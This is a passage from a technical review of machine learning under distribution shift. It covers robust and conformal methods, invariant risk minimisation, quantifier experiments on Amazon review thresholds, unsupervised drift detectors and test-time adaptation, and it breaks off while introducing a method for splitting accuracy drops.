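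Sahoo and colleagues tested their method on two American surveys from 2021. They trained models on an online survey with 1.1 million responses and a response rate of 2–10% to predict a score for anxiety and depression, then evaluated them on a telephone survey with a response rate of 44%. As Γ increased, the loss on the telephone survey first fell and then rose, while the loss on the online survey kept rising. With neural networks, the conditional method had a lower loss on the telephone survey than the joint method at every value of Γ. The telephone survey used a different question, and the researchers converted its answers to scores with a formula fitted to older data, so part of the apparent shift may come from the conversion. Their statistical theory assumes continuous outcomes rather than class labels.

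The same idea applies to policies, which are rules that choose an action for each person. In *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024) keep P(X) fixed, let the distribution of rewards at each input change by a KL divergence of at most δ, and look for the policy with the highest worst-case average reward. In simulations with δ = 0.1 and 19,500 training examples, their policy had an estimated worst-case reward of 0.168, compared with 0.062 for a method designed for joint shifts. Their method maximises this quantity, so a large advantage is unsurprising. When they instead generated random shifts of the permitted size and took the lowest reward, the figures were 0.217 and 0.202, a gain of about 7%. They also prove that the gap between the learned policy and the best robust one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the source data grow, although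 more data do not reduce the amount of change that the policy has to withstand.

### Separating covariate shift from concept shift

When P(X) and P(Y|X) both change, an analyst can measure the change in P(X) from unlabelled target data. A method that guards against the worst possible change in the joint distribution therefore uses much of its radius unnecessarily. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, build conformal sets that treat the two changes separately. They correct for the covariate shift by reweighting the calibration items, using a classifier that distinguishes source inputs from target inputs, and then raise the calibration level to allow for a change in P(Y|X) of at most ρ at each input.

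The higher level comes from asking how far coverage could fall. If the sets cover a share β of items before the change in P(Y|X) and a share z afterwards, a KL limit of ρ implies that

$$z \ln\frac{z}{\beta} + (1-z)\ln\frac{1-z}{1-\beta} \le \rho$$

To guarantee z = 0.90 when ρ is 0.01, one has to calibrate at β ≈ 0.937. With ρ = 0.05, the level rises to about 0.969. It never reaches 100% for any finite ρ, because the KL limit excludes flips of certain labels. With total variation it reaches 100% when ρ equals the permitted miss rate. (Ai and Ren print a weaker condition, with half of ρ, but their own definition implies the whole of it.)

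Ai and Ren's simulation has a numeric outcome, 50 input features and a true ρ of 0.01. They compared their method with ordinary conformal prediction, a version that corrects only for covariate shift, and a method by Cauchois and colleagues that guards against joint shifts. The first two alternatives fell short of the 90% coverage target. The joint method often returned infinitely long intervals because it had too few calibration items. In the setting with the largest covariate shift, the KL divergence between the input distributions is 0.64, so the joint radius has to be 0.65 instead of 0.01. That radius requires a calibration level of about 99.994%, which needs about 17,000 calibration items, and the experiment had 1,000. Ai and Ren's method achieved almost exactly 90% coverage with finite intervals when ρ was set correctly.

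Ai and Ren found the same pattern in three tests based on real data, with a coverage target of 80%. In the first, a model trained on census records from New York predicted whether people in South Dakota earn more than $50,000. The second used data from a psychology study to predict how willing participants in a repeat of the study were to share news headlines. In the third, they simulated outcomes for 10,391 students and removed two of the students' characteristics to create a hidden variable. Coverage fell below 80% each time with ordinary conformal prediction and with the covariate correction, while the joint method was too conservative. Ai and Ren's sets had roughly the right coverage for a wide range of ρ and were considerably smaller than the joint method's. These results suggest that real changes in P(Y|X) can be modest enough for a small radius to be useful, although three datasets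 are not many.

### Learning what stays the same

Invariance methods use labelled data from several environments, such as hospitals or years, instead of a radius. Suppose an object's shape indicates its correct label 75% of the time in every environment, while its colour indicates it 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in another and 10% in the target. A classifier that uses colour is right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the target, while one that uses shape is right 75% of the time everywhere. P(Y|X) changes if X includes colour, but P(Y|shape) does not.

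Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, is meant to find features like shape automatically. It searches for a transformation Φ of the inputs such that the same classifier on top of Φ is optimal in every training environment, and selects the solution with the lowest average training loss. Because this is hard to compute, the practical version adds a penalty that grows when the classifier could be improved in any single environment.

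*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others, the environmental features, have one that varies. If there is unlimited data from each environment and the inputs are a linear function of these features, invariant risk minimization finds the right classifier when there are more environments than environmental features. Otherwise, it relies on environmental features.

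For example, suppose two environmental features average 1 and 3 for positive items in one environment, and 3 and 1 in another, with the signs reversed for negative items and the same spread throughout. Each feature's relation to the label varies, but their sum averages 4 for positive items in both environments, so it appears invariant. In a target environment where the averages for positive items are −1 and −3, the sum predicts the wrong label.

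The result for nonlinear models is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a classifier can almost minimise the penalised training objective and behave almost exactly like the ideal one on the training environments, yet behave like a classifier from ordinary training in sufficiently different environments. If the relation between the environmental features and the label is reversed, its accuracy is close to zero. This is possible because the penalty depends only on how the classifier behaves where training inputs occur. A good score on the training objective therefore guarantees little about distant environments, although the theorem does not show that training would find this classifier.

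Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show that the practical version can miss simple invariances and then do worse than ordinary training in a new environment. According to *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022), which restates one of their results for problems like the one with shapes and colours, this failure can persist even with infinitely many additional environments if the model minimises squared error and the shape is wrong less than about 14.6% of the time.

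Rothenhäusler and colleagues specify more explicitly which changes their anchor regression method covers. This linear method for predicting numbers penalises the part of the error that an observed variable, such as the environment, can explain. With a penalty weight of γ, it minimises the worst-case squared error over shifts up to √γ times as large as those seen between environments, in the same directions. Like invariant risk minimisation, it does not protect against kinds of change absent from the training environments. If someone redefines the classes so that the shape itself gets a new label, the invariant classifier will still give the old label with high confidence, because the shape had that label in every training environment.

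### Choosing the radius

All the guarantees with a radius share the weakness that someone has to choose the radius. By the two-world argument, no computation on the unlabelled review texts can distinguish a radius of 0.2 from a radius of 0. The choice mattered in the health surveys, where too large a Γ made the predictions worse. Sahoo and colleagues could see where the loss began to rise only because they had the target outcomes.

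Ai and Ren suggest choosing the radius from knowledge of the application where it exists. Otherwise, they suggest estimating an upper limit from a few target labels or, if there are none, computing the prediction sets for several radii and letting the user weigh robustness against set size. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) avoids a fixed radius by continually adjusting the calibration level, but this requires true labels to keep arriving.

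Trying a series of radii amounts to a sensitivity analysis, a technique from causal inference for finding how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose a classifier has a source error of 4% and its users can accept 10%. The classifier meets this requirement if the new rule relabels at most 6% of inputs or, when labels are uncertain, if no input-label pair becomes more than 2.5 times as probable. The users still have to decide whether a larger change is plausible, but that question is more concrete than whether the model is robust.

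The source data can sometimes help to determine whether a change would stay within the bound. A shop that might raise its cut point by one star can count its three-star reviews in advance. Three-star reviews make up 9.4% of the actual book reviews, so the change would exceed a tolerance of 6%. This works because the old records contain the star ratings as well as the two classes. Counting the reviews near the boundary would be harder if the records contained only "positive" and "negative".

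The guarantee also remains useful when the radius is wrong. If someone calibrates at 95% to allow for a total variation distance of 0.05 and the actual distance is 0.08, coverage is still at least 87%.

Past changes can also suggest how large a change to allow for. With labelled data from eleven successive years, an analyst can measure how much coverage fell between each year and the next, which is easier than estimating a distance between distributions. If the next change is drawn from the same distribution as the previous ten, the chance that it exceeds all of them is at most one in eleven. A model that stays in use for several years needs a larger allowance because the changes can add up. For example, five changes that each relabel 3% of inputs may relabel 15% in total.

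This reasoning assumes that the next change will be of the same kind as the earlier ones. In the examination whose pass mark rose by 0.1 points a year, each change relabelled 1% of candidates, so the record supports a radius of 0.01. If the examiners then reset the mark from 4.0 to 3.0, they relabel 10% of candidates, ten times as many as in any earlier year.

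## Experiments on quantifiers when the class boundary moves

The star-rating arithmetic assumes a perfect classifier. Real classifiers make mistakes, which could lessen or worsen the effect of a new definition. González and colleagues measured this effect on six quantifiers that rely on a real classifier.

The experiments used the balanced Amazon reviews from the star example, leaving out those shorter than 200 characters and those that no user had marked as useful. The threshold for a positive review was 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 or 4.5 stars and varied independently in the training and test data, giving 16 combinations, four of them with no change. Each training set had 5,000 reviews and each test sample had 500. There were ten training sets for each training threshold, and 50 test samples per training set for each test threshold, so each quantifier estimated the prevalence of positive reviews in 8,000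 samples.

The classifier was always a logistic regression on word counts, with more weight on rarer words. The researchers tuned it separately for each quantifier, using held-out training reviews labelled under the old definition. Three of the six quantifiers were introduced earlier: classify and count (CC); adjusted classify and count (ACC), which corrects CC for the classifier's error rates; and SLD, which uses expectation maximisation. The fourth, probabilistic classify and count (PCC), averages the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its decisions. Probabilistic adjusted classify and count (PACC) applies a correction like that of ACC to this average. The last, DyS, makes one histogram of the classifier's probabilities for positive source items and another for negative ones, then looks for the mixture of the two that best matches the histogram of the test sample.

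### What each step costs

Every method's error grew with the distance between the training and test thresholds. All six overestimated the prevalence when the test threshold was higher and underestimated it when it was lower. González and colleagues show these errors only in a figure, because they expected methods not designed for such a change to fail this way.

The approximate size of the errors follows from the design. With a perfect classifier, CC has an error of 0.2 when the threshold moves by one star, as in the star example, so the error is 0.4 for two stars and 0.6 for three.

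Something similar holds for all six methods with an imperfect classifier. Because moving the test threshold does not change the texts, the average estimate for a given training threshold is the same under all four test thresholds. If $p_L$ and $p_U$ are the prevalences in the training and test data and $c_L$ and $c_U$ the thresholds, the average error is

$$E[\hat p] - p_U = (E[\hat p] - p_L) + (p_L - p_U) = \text{bias} + 0.2\,(c_U - c_L)$$

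where the bias is the average error that the method makes without any change of definition. A method that is accurate in the source will thus be wrong by about 0.2 per step.

This also means that ranking the methods under pure concept shift doesn't show which one handles a new definition better. If one of them does better after the threshold moves, that is because of a bias or level of noise it already had. CC with a perfect classifier has an average error of 0.25 over all 16 combinations, the same as a trivial method that ignores the test sample and returns the training prevalence. González and colleagues describe this trivial method as a baseline that any genuine quantifier should beat under dataset shift. A quantifier that always returns 0.5 has a lower average error, 0.20.

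The same researchers' experiment on label shift shows how different the outcome is when the assumptions of these methods hold. They varied the prevalence in training from 0.02 to 0.98 and in the test samples from 0 to 1, and gave each method 60,500 samples. The table compares the mean absolute errors, taking the larger value where a rise and a fall in prevalence gave different ones, with the errors of a perfect classifier when a new definition changes the prevalence by the same amount:

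| Change in prevalence | CC, label shift | ACC, label shift | SLD, label shift | CC with a perfect classifier, concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.064 | 0.046 | 0.018 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.127 | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.213 | 0.096 | 0.034 | 0.6 |

SLD's mean error stayed below 0.05 even for larger label shifts, and the errors of DyS and PACC were only slightly larger. ACC was less stable and occasionally made very large errors when almost all the training reviews belonged to one class. In 46 of its 100 worst cases, the denominator of its correction was below 0.05.

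The two experiments differ somewhat in setup. For label shift, González and colleagues set the threshold at three stars and removed the three-star reviews, which are presumably the hardest to classify. They also calibrated the classifier for SLD but not for the other methods. These differences may explain a few hundredths, but not the gap between 0.034 and 0.6.

SLD was not always the best method when the class definition stayed the same. In a third experiment, the researchers changed the proportions of book and electronics reviews. When they trained only on electronics and tested only on books, with half of the reviews positive in both, SLD's error was 0.200 and PCC's was 0.065. But when they changed the share of books by 50 percentage points and also raised the prevalence of positive reviews from 0.5 to 0.75, SLD's error was 0.02 to 0.03 and PCC's was about 0.11. Choosing a quantifier therefore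 requires some idea of which shift to expect, but González and colleagues know of no general way to identify the type of shift reliably.

### Errors that cancel

A change of definition can also make a biased method look good. González and colleagues showed this by fixing the training prevalence at 0.5 and the test prevalence at 0.75, whatever the thresholds were. Without a change of definition, this is ordinary label shift, and SLD had a very low error, while PCC underestimated the prevalence by about 0.15 because it does not correct for the new class frequencies. PCC's error shrank when the test threshold was higher than the training threshold. The classifier still labelled some reviews as positive that had become negative, and this overestimate offset part of the underestimate.

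A simple model shows how this can reverse the ranking. Suppose that the classifier gives an average probability of 0.7 to reviews that are positive under the training definition and 0.3 to the others. PCC is then correct at a prevalence of 0.5, and at 0.75 it returns 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.60, which matches the measured error of 0.15. Suppose also that SLD correctly recovers the share of reviews that are positive under the training definition. Let only five-star reviews count as positive in the test sample, so that they make up 75% of it and each of the other ratings makes up 6.25%. The true prevalence is 0.75 in every row:

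| Positive in training | Share of test reviews positive under the training definition | Error of PCC | Error of SLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 stars | 0.750 | −0.150 | 0 |
| 4 or 5 stars | 0.813 | −0.125 | +0.063 |
| 3 to 5 stars | 0.875 | −0.100 | +0.125 |
| 2 to 5 stars | 0.938 | −0.075 | +0.188 |

Neither method adapts to the new definition, although PCC appears to be the better one when the definitions differ by two steps or more, and its error seems to fall as they move apart. This advantage depends on the prevalence and the threshold both rising. If the threshold instead falls, from three or more stars in training to two or more in the test sample, the two errors have the same sign, and PCC's error grows from 0.15 to 0.225.

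González and colleagues call the improvement accidental and warn against crediting the quantifier for it. Their demonstration combines concept shift with a change in P(X), because they had to resample the reviews to keep the prevalence at 0.75. That makes it more relevant in practice, since a new definition and a change in the inputs can easily coincide. Anyone who tests a quantifier on one before-and-after comparison could mistake such a coincidence for robustness. It is safer to move the threshold in both directions, vary the prevalence separately and report whether each estimate was too high or too low, because the cancellation is visible only in the signs of the errors, which mean absolute error leaves out.

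Errors can also cancel when the class definition stays the same. In another experiment, two thirds of the positive training reviews were about books and one third were about electronics. The researchers then changed only the number of positive book reviews in the test samples. When they removed many of these, the prevalence fell, and CC and PCC overestimated it as usual. But most of the remaining positive reviews were about electronics, which the classifier missed more often, and this reduced the overestimate. CC and PCC did better than under a label shift of the same size, while the more sophisticated methods tended to do worse because their corrections assume that the contents of each class stay the same.

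Classifiers have a related problem. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) splits a change in a classifier's performance, to a first approximation, into a part due to the concept and a part due to the class frequencies. According to the paper, a detector that monitors the error rate may raise an alarm when only the class frequencies have changed. The detector could also miss a change in the labelling function if the two parts have opposite signs.

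### Whether a later phase of learning is necessary

González and colleagues argue that dealing with concept shift requires a later phase of learning, in which the model receives information about the new relation between inputs and labels, possibly as new labelled examples. They argue this because the change happens outside the learning procedure and no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in that relation. They suggest continual learning as a model for this later phase. When they wrote, they knew of no quantifier designed for concept shift.

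The experiment is consistent with this argument, but most of the support comes from theory. None of the six quantifiers received information about the new threshold, so they were certain to fail. The study also did not test a quantifier retrained on new labels, so it cannot show how much retraining would help or how many labels retraining would need.

All the data came from one collection of reviews, but this matters little for the negative half of the argument, because the two-world proof applies to any dataset. González and colleagues chose this collection because it is very large and has both product categories and ordered ratings, a combination few datasets offer.

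The size of the errors is less general, because it depends on the equal shares of the star ratings. With the original proportions, a perfect classifier would lead to these errors:

| Change of threshold | Balanced ratings | Books | Electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.200 | 0.071 | 0.079 |
| 2.5 to 3.5 | 0.200 | 0.094 | 0.093 |
| 3.5 to 4.5 | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.178 |
| 1.5 to 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.325 | 0.350 |

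Using logistic regression throughout is not a serious weakness, because a better classifier would reduce the bias and noise of the estimates but not the gap between the old and new prevalences. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* also found that tuning the classifier had only a limited effect in most cases, though tuning is not the same as replacing logistic regression with a modern language model. The choice of classifier matters more for the errors that cancel, because their size depends on the classifier's bias.

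The most important limitation is that the researchers tested only one kind of boundary change, in which a threshold moves along an ordered scale. Every item that changes class then goes in the same direction, which is the worst case for a quantifier. Other changes can leave its estimates accurate. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of estimating the shares of local and world news, where the classes depend on a frame of reference. Suppose that a newspaper group trains a quantifier for readers in Naples and then uses it for readers in Toronto. Articles about Naples become world news, and articles about Toronto become local news. If there are equally many of each, the prevalence of local news does not change, and a quantifier that was accurate in Naples still gives the right share, even though the classifier gets all of these articles wrong.

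The experiment also keeps P(X) the same, except in the demonstration of cancelling errors. González and colleagues mention a virus that mutates and produces different symptoms, which changes both the inputs and their relation to the labels. They exclude such cases because none of the four distributions would stay the same, which they think makes the problem essentially unlearnable. That seems too strong in general, because a known relation between the change in symptoms and the change in labels could make the prevalence identifiable, as in the hidden-group model. In that model, all four distributions can change, but everything within each group stays the same.

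Whether the later phase has to involve learning depends on how broadly "learning" is defined. A shop that kept the star ratings of its training reviews can relabel them with the new threshold and train a new quantifier without collecting new labels. If it already has a quantifier that estimates the share of each star rating, it does not need to retrain. It can add up the shares of four-star and five-star reviews, leaving out the three-star reviews that the old definition included. However, *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* found worse performance with several classes than with two. Both approaches work only if the new boundary falls between categories that the old records distinguish. Both also require the shop to know the new threshold, so the argument still holds to the extent that adapting to the change requires information about it.

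### Quantification studies since then

Several more recent papers define concept shift but do not study it in their experiments. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) compares quantifiers, including SLD and PACC, under covariate shift and label shift. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) defines concept shift with the news example, then addresses covariate shift in networks of connected items. According to the earlier paper on graphs, quantification under concept shift or covariate shift often requires additional assumptions or domain knowledge.

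Published evidence on the subject still seems thin. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that researchers have tested most quantifiers under label shift and have studied the other two types of shift considerably less. This imbalance can mislead users, because a method's good record under label shift is no evidence of how it will perform when somebody revises the classes.

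The QCDS 2026 workshop, held in Naples in September 2026, succeeded a series devoted to quantification alone and broadened its scope to quantification and classification under dataset shift. Its call for papers lists the detection and measurement of different types of shift among its topics, along with new datasets and evaluation protocols. Moreo and Sebastiani (2026), in *Proceedings of the 1st International Workshop on Quantification and Classification*, describe classifiers and quantifiers as vulnerable to dataset shift, at least when they are not designed for the type of shift at hand.

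## Experiments on classifiers that see only unlabelled data

People who run a classifier can use unlabelled inputs to detect a change, estimate the classifier's current accuracy, or adjust the classifier. Researchers have tested all three uses, but in most tests the labelling function either stayed the same or changed together with the inputs.

### How detectors compare windows of data

An unsupervised drift detector compares a reference window of older data with a window of recent data and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a threshold. The simplest version in Cloudera Fast Forward Labs' *Inferring Concept Drift Without Labeled Data* (2021) tests one feature at a time, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two windows. This distance is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 0.12 with 250 items in each window, or about 0.06 with 1,000. Larger windows can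 therefore reveal smaller changes but take longer to fill.

Testing many features also produces false alarms. With 33 independent features and no change in the data, the chance that at least one feature crosses the 5% threshold is 82%. The usual correction divides the threshold by the number of features, which makes each test less sensitive.

Gözüaçık, Büyükçakır and colleagues (2019) use all the features at once in *Unsupervised concept drift detection with a discriminative classifier*. Their detector, D3, trains a second classifier to tell old items from recent ones and raises an alarm if that classifier separates them well enough.

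Other detectors compare the probabilities that the deployed classifier assigns to items in each window. This avoids alarms about changes in features that the classifier ignores. However, the classifier computes these probabilities from the inputs, so if P(X) stays the same, their distribution does too. In the star example, these detectors would also miss the new cut point.

### When detection needs labels

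Labels often arrive late. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs give the example of credit card fraud, which customers may report only months after the transaction. *Change with Delayed Labeling* (Zliobaite, 2010) analysed which changes can be detected in the meantime. According to Gomes's (2021) summary, this depends on how the change affects both P(X) and the posterior. A change in the posterior can be detected before labels arrive only if it also changes P(X).

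Even when labels do arrive, the error rate can be a poor guide to whether the labelling function has changed. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, point out that a fixed model's error can change while the best model stays the same, and the reverse. Suppose there are six equally common inputs, and the classifier must be a threshold rule:

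| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old correct label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New correct label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Best threshold rule, before and after | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A third of the inputs have changed label, but the same rule is best in both periods and makes one error in six each time. A detector that receives every label but monitors only the error rate would miss the change. If the labels instead stay as they were, but input 1 makes up half of the data and the others a tenth each, the rule's error rises to 50% although the labelling function has not changed. Retraining would help, because a rule that labels everything 1 has an error of 20%.

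*On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (2023), by the same researchers, proves that both kinds of mismatch occur for any set of classifiers of limited complexity, apart from trivial cases. A very flexible model avoids them in theory, but it needs more data. The paper also shows that the posterior is unchanged exactly when the label is independent of time, given the input. Statisticians have proved that no useful test of such conditional independence works for all distributions. A change in P(X) is easier to detect, because some tests find any such change given enough data.

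Hinder and colleagues recommend using a general detector to find when the data changed, then a test with labels to check whether the posterior changed. Their proof that the general detector finds every change applies to the joint distribution of inputs and labels. A detector that receives only inputs misses a change in the posterior alone.

One experiment tested ShapeDD, an input-only detector, on streams of six blocks with 250 items each. The real datasets were first shuffled to remove unknown changes, and labels were then switched to create a new labelling function. The labelling function and the inputs changed together once in each stream, at the start of the fourth block. Other blocks began with a change in the inputs alone. The table compares ShapeDD with one of the better label-based methods, which applies a test called KSWIN to the errors of a single classifier. The F1 score combines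 the share of alarms that are right with the share of changes found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Data | ShapeDD: F1 | ShapeDD: new labelling function found | KSWIN: F1 | KSWIN: new labelling function found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.36 | 72% | 0.73 | 84% |
| Forest | 0.29 | 66% | 0.13 | 18% |
| RBF | 0.45 | 100% | 0.43 | 50% |
| SEA | 0.35 | 97% | 0.00 | 1% |
| STAGGER | 0.49 | 100% | 0.99 | 99% |
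| Weather | 0.41 | 86% | 0.52 | 74% |

ShapeDD usually raised an alarm when the labelling function changed, and on some datasets it did far better than a method that received every label. But it could detect these changes only because the inputs changed at the same time. Only 20% to 29% of its alarms coincided with a change in the labelling function, and most of the others followed changes in the inputs alone. By the paper's count, a detector that found every input change and raised no other alarm would have an F1 score of 0.33 for detecting changes in the labelling function.

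### Seven detectors on eleven streams

*A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 61 publications and tested seven detectors that never need labels. Only one of its eleven real-world streams had both the known times of change and the stable periods between changes that are needed to count false alarms. That stream, a version of the INSECTS dataset, has 52,848 items and five abrupt changes.

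Their main measure is the mean time ratio, which is the average time between false alarms divided by the average delay in detecting a change, multiplied by the share of changes found. These are the results for each detector's best setting, with times in items:

| Detector | Mean time ratio | Time between false alarms | Delay | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 104.6 | 20,664 | 92 | 60% |
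| BNDM | 33.7 | 4,927 | 146 | 0% |
| SPLL | 31.2 | 5,185 | 133 | 20% |
| CSDDM | 10.6 | 2,328 | 220 | 0% |
| OCDD | 7.9 | 3,348 | 340 | 20% |
| IBDD | 7.0 | 2,451 | 211 | 40% |
| UDetect | 4.7 | 1,446 | 248 | 20% |

D3 has by far the best ratio, but it missed three of the five changes. BNDM found all five but raised false alarms about four times as often. The better choice depends on whether a missed change is worse than an unnecessary check. The figures are optimistic because Lukats and colleagues used the known times of change to choose the best settings. A user without that information could easily choose worse ones. For example, almost half of UDetect's runs raised no alarm.

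For the other streams, Lukats and colleagues measured the accuracy of a decision tree that restarted from scratch after every alarm. The tree received the correct label after each prediction, so these results don't show how a system without labels would perform. Accuracy is also a doubtful measure of the detectors, because it tended to rise with the number of alarms, up to a point, whether or not the alarms were correct. On one stream with 40 classes, repeating the previous item's label is correct about 90% of the time, so forgetting all but the latest items works well. When Hinder and colleagues reset models on streams with no change, accuracy fell as the resets became more frequent.

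Nobody knows exactly what changed in most of the real streams. Lukats and colleagues left out many standard artificial streams because only the labelling function changes in them, and the detectors could not have found such changes. They built two streams, each with 30 points where inputs and labels change together. At their best settings, five of the seven detectors found all 30 changes in one stream, and six found all 30 in the other. This is strong evidence that the detectors work when the inputs change clearly, but we can learn little from it about how often a new labelling function comes with such a change.

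### Estimating accuracy without labels

An alarm does not measure how much accuracy has fallen. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimate the drop with a method called average thresholded confidence (ATC). Each item gets a confidence score, such as the probability of its most likely class. ATC sets a threshold so that, among labelled source items held out of training, the share scoring below it equals the classifier's error rate on those items. The share of target items below the same threshold is the estimate of the target error.

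Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 held-out items wrong. The threshold goes just above the 100th lowest confidence score. If 250 of 1,000 target items fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 75%. The items below the threshold need not be the ones the classifier gets wrong, as long as there are as many of them as there are errors.

Garg and colleagues compared ATC with several alternatives. One uses the classifier's average confidence as the estimate of its accuracy. Another trains two classifiers on the same data and uses their disagreement rate as the estimate of the error rate. The table gives the average error of the estimates, in percentage points, for classifiers calibrated on source data. The ATC column is for the version that scores confidence by entropy, a measure of how evenly the classifier spreads probability over the classes.

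| Data | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificially corrupted images | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The estimates are accurate enough to be useful on most of these datasets, but much worse in the last two rows. There the classes stay the same but contain subgroups absent from training, as when a classifier learns "dog" from some breeds and must then recognise others. An error of 18 points could make a failing classifier look acceptable. None of the tests deliberately changed the labelling function.

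Garg and colleagues prove that some assumption about the shift is unavoidable. If the classifier can be any function of the input, its target accuracy is identifiable only if the target posterior is. For two classes, the argument is short. Suppose two posteriors, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, both fit the available data. Let h label an input positive wherever $Q_1$ gives that label the higher probability, and negative elsewhere. Its accuracy under the two posteriors then differs by

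$$E\,\bigl|Q_1(Y=1 \mid X) - Q_2(Y=1 \mid X)\bigr|$$

This is positive unless the two posteriors agree almost everywhere, so no estimate of h's accuracy can be right under both.

In the earlier infection example, 44% of people in the target cough. A classifier that labels everyone with a cough as infected has a target accuracy of 80% if the change is a label shift, but 68% if it is a covariate shift. No method can estimate this accuracy correctly in both cases from unlabelled data alone.

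The theorem still allows some individual estimates to be correct. The classifier that tosses a coin for each three-star review, for example, is 90% accurate under either cut point. But the confidence scores have the same distribution after the shop raises the cut point, so ATC would still estimate 100% accuracy for the classifier that learned the old cut point perfectly, when its true accuracy is 80%.

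### Adapting the classifier during use

Test-time adaptation updates a trained model on the unlabelled inputs that it receives in use. A well-known method is Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues introduced in 2021. It makes the model's predictions more confident by minimising their entropy. With two classes and a probability p for the positive one, the entropy is

$$H = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

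The entropy of a prediction is zero when the model is certain and highest when the predicted probability p is 0.5. For each batch, Tent recalculates the averages and spreads that the network uses to normalise its features. It then adjusts a small set of scaling and shifting parameters to lower the entropy.

The effect on a single prediction follows from the derivative. Let z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is positive when the model favours the positive class. Then

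$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p)$$

Lowering the entropy therefore pushes z further from zero, towards whichever label the model already prefers. But all inputs share the same parameters, so confident predictions can move uncertain ones across the boundary. This can help if, for example, the images become darker but the classes remain well separated. Gradual self-training relies on a similar effect.

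If the labelling function has changed, the same step makes the predictions worse. Suppose the model gives a three-star review a probability of 0.70 of being positive, and the shop then starts counting only reviews with at least four stars as positive. One step of size 1 on z raises the probability to about 0.74, although the correct label is now negative, and the logarithmic loss rises from 1.20 to 1.33. Recalculating the averages does not help either, because the distribution of the texts has not changed. A model that is confident under the old definition can have the same entropy as one that is confident and right.

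*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Hao Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared ten such methods and found problems even when the definitions of the classes did not change. Good settings are hard to choose without labels, because each update affects how the model handles later batches. Results also depend heavily on the original model, and no method handled all the common types of shift, even under favourable conditions. The tests included cases like the earlier one with shapes and colours, where a superficial feature no longer predicts the label as it did in training. Such cases are easier than a redefinition of the classes, because other features still predict the label reliably.

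### What an alarm is worth

These tools can still help because many events change the inputs and the labelling function together. Instacart, a grocery delivery company, used a model to predict whether products would be in stock. According to Cloudera Fast Forward Labs, the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% during the COVID-19 pandemic. Shoppers had begun to stockpile goods they had seldom bought before, and such a change in purchases should be visible without labels.

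Their counterexample is a customer of a clothing shop who moves from the tropics to Alaska. Warm coats become relevant and light shirts irrelevant, while the shop's products stay the same. They count this as a change in the posterior alone, although they also list the customer's location among the inputs. The example works only if the shop doesn't learn the new address. If it does, the inputs change too, and a detector might register the change.

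The experiments cannot show how common each situation is. ShapeDD did well because Hinder and colleagues changed the inputs at the same moment as the labels, and Lukats and colleagues did the same in the two streams they built. The star reviews are equally artificial in the opposite direction.

Monitoring the inputs can save a lot of labelling even if input changes correlate imperfectly with changes in the labelling function. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs quote an estimate that labelling 0.5% of 500 million daily tweets would cost $50,000 a day. Suppose a smaller system runs for 100 months and its labelling function changes ten times. Eight of those changes also affect the inputs, and the inputs change harmlessly another 20 times. If a detector finds every input change and people label 200 items after each alarm, they label 5,600 items and discover up to eight of the ten changes. Labelling 200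 items every month would take 20,000 labels and could reveal all ten. Adding a small random sample, labelled at regular intervals regardless of alarms, would give people a chance to find the two changes that the detector misses.

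## How often the relation changes in real data and deployed systems

Tests in which researchers create the shift cannot show how often P(Y|X) changes in practice. Real data with labels from both the source and the target can help. But a drop in accuracy from source to target does not prove that P(Y|X) has changed, because accuracy also falls if P(Y|X) stays the same and the target contains a larger share of difficult inputs.

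### Splitting a drop in accuracy

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the loss of accuracy into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed P(Y|X). Their method, DISDE, compares the classifier's error rates in source and target on the same inputs. Some inputs may occur in only one of the two, so the comparison uses a shared distribution M, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both:

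$$m(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

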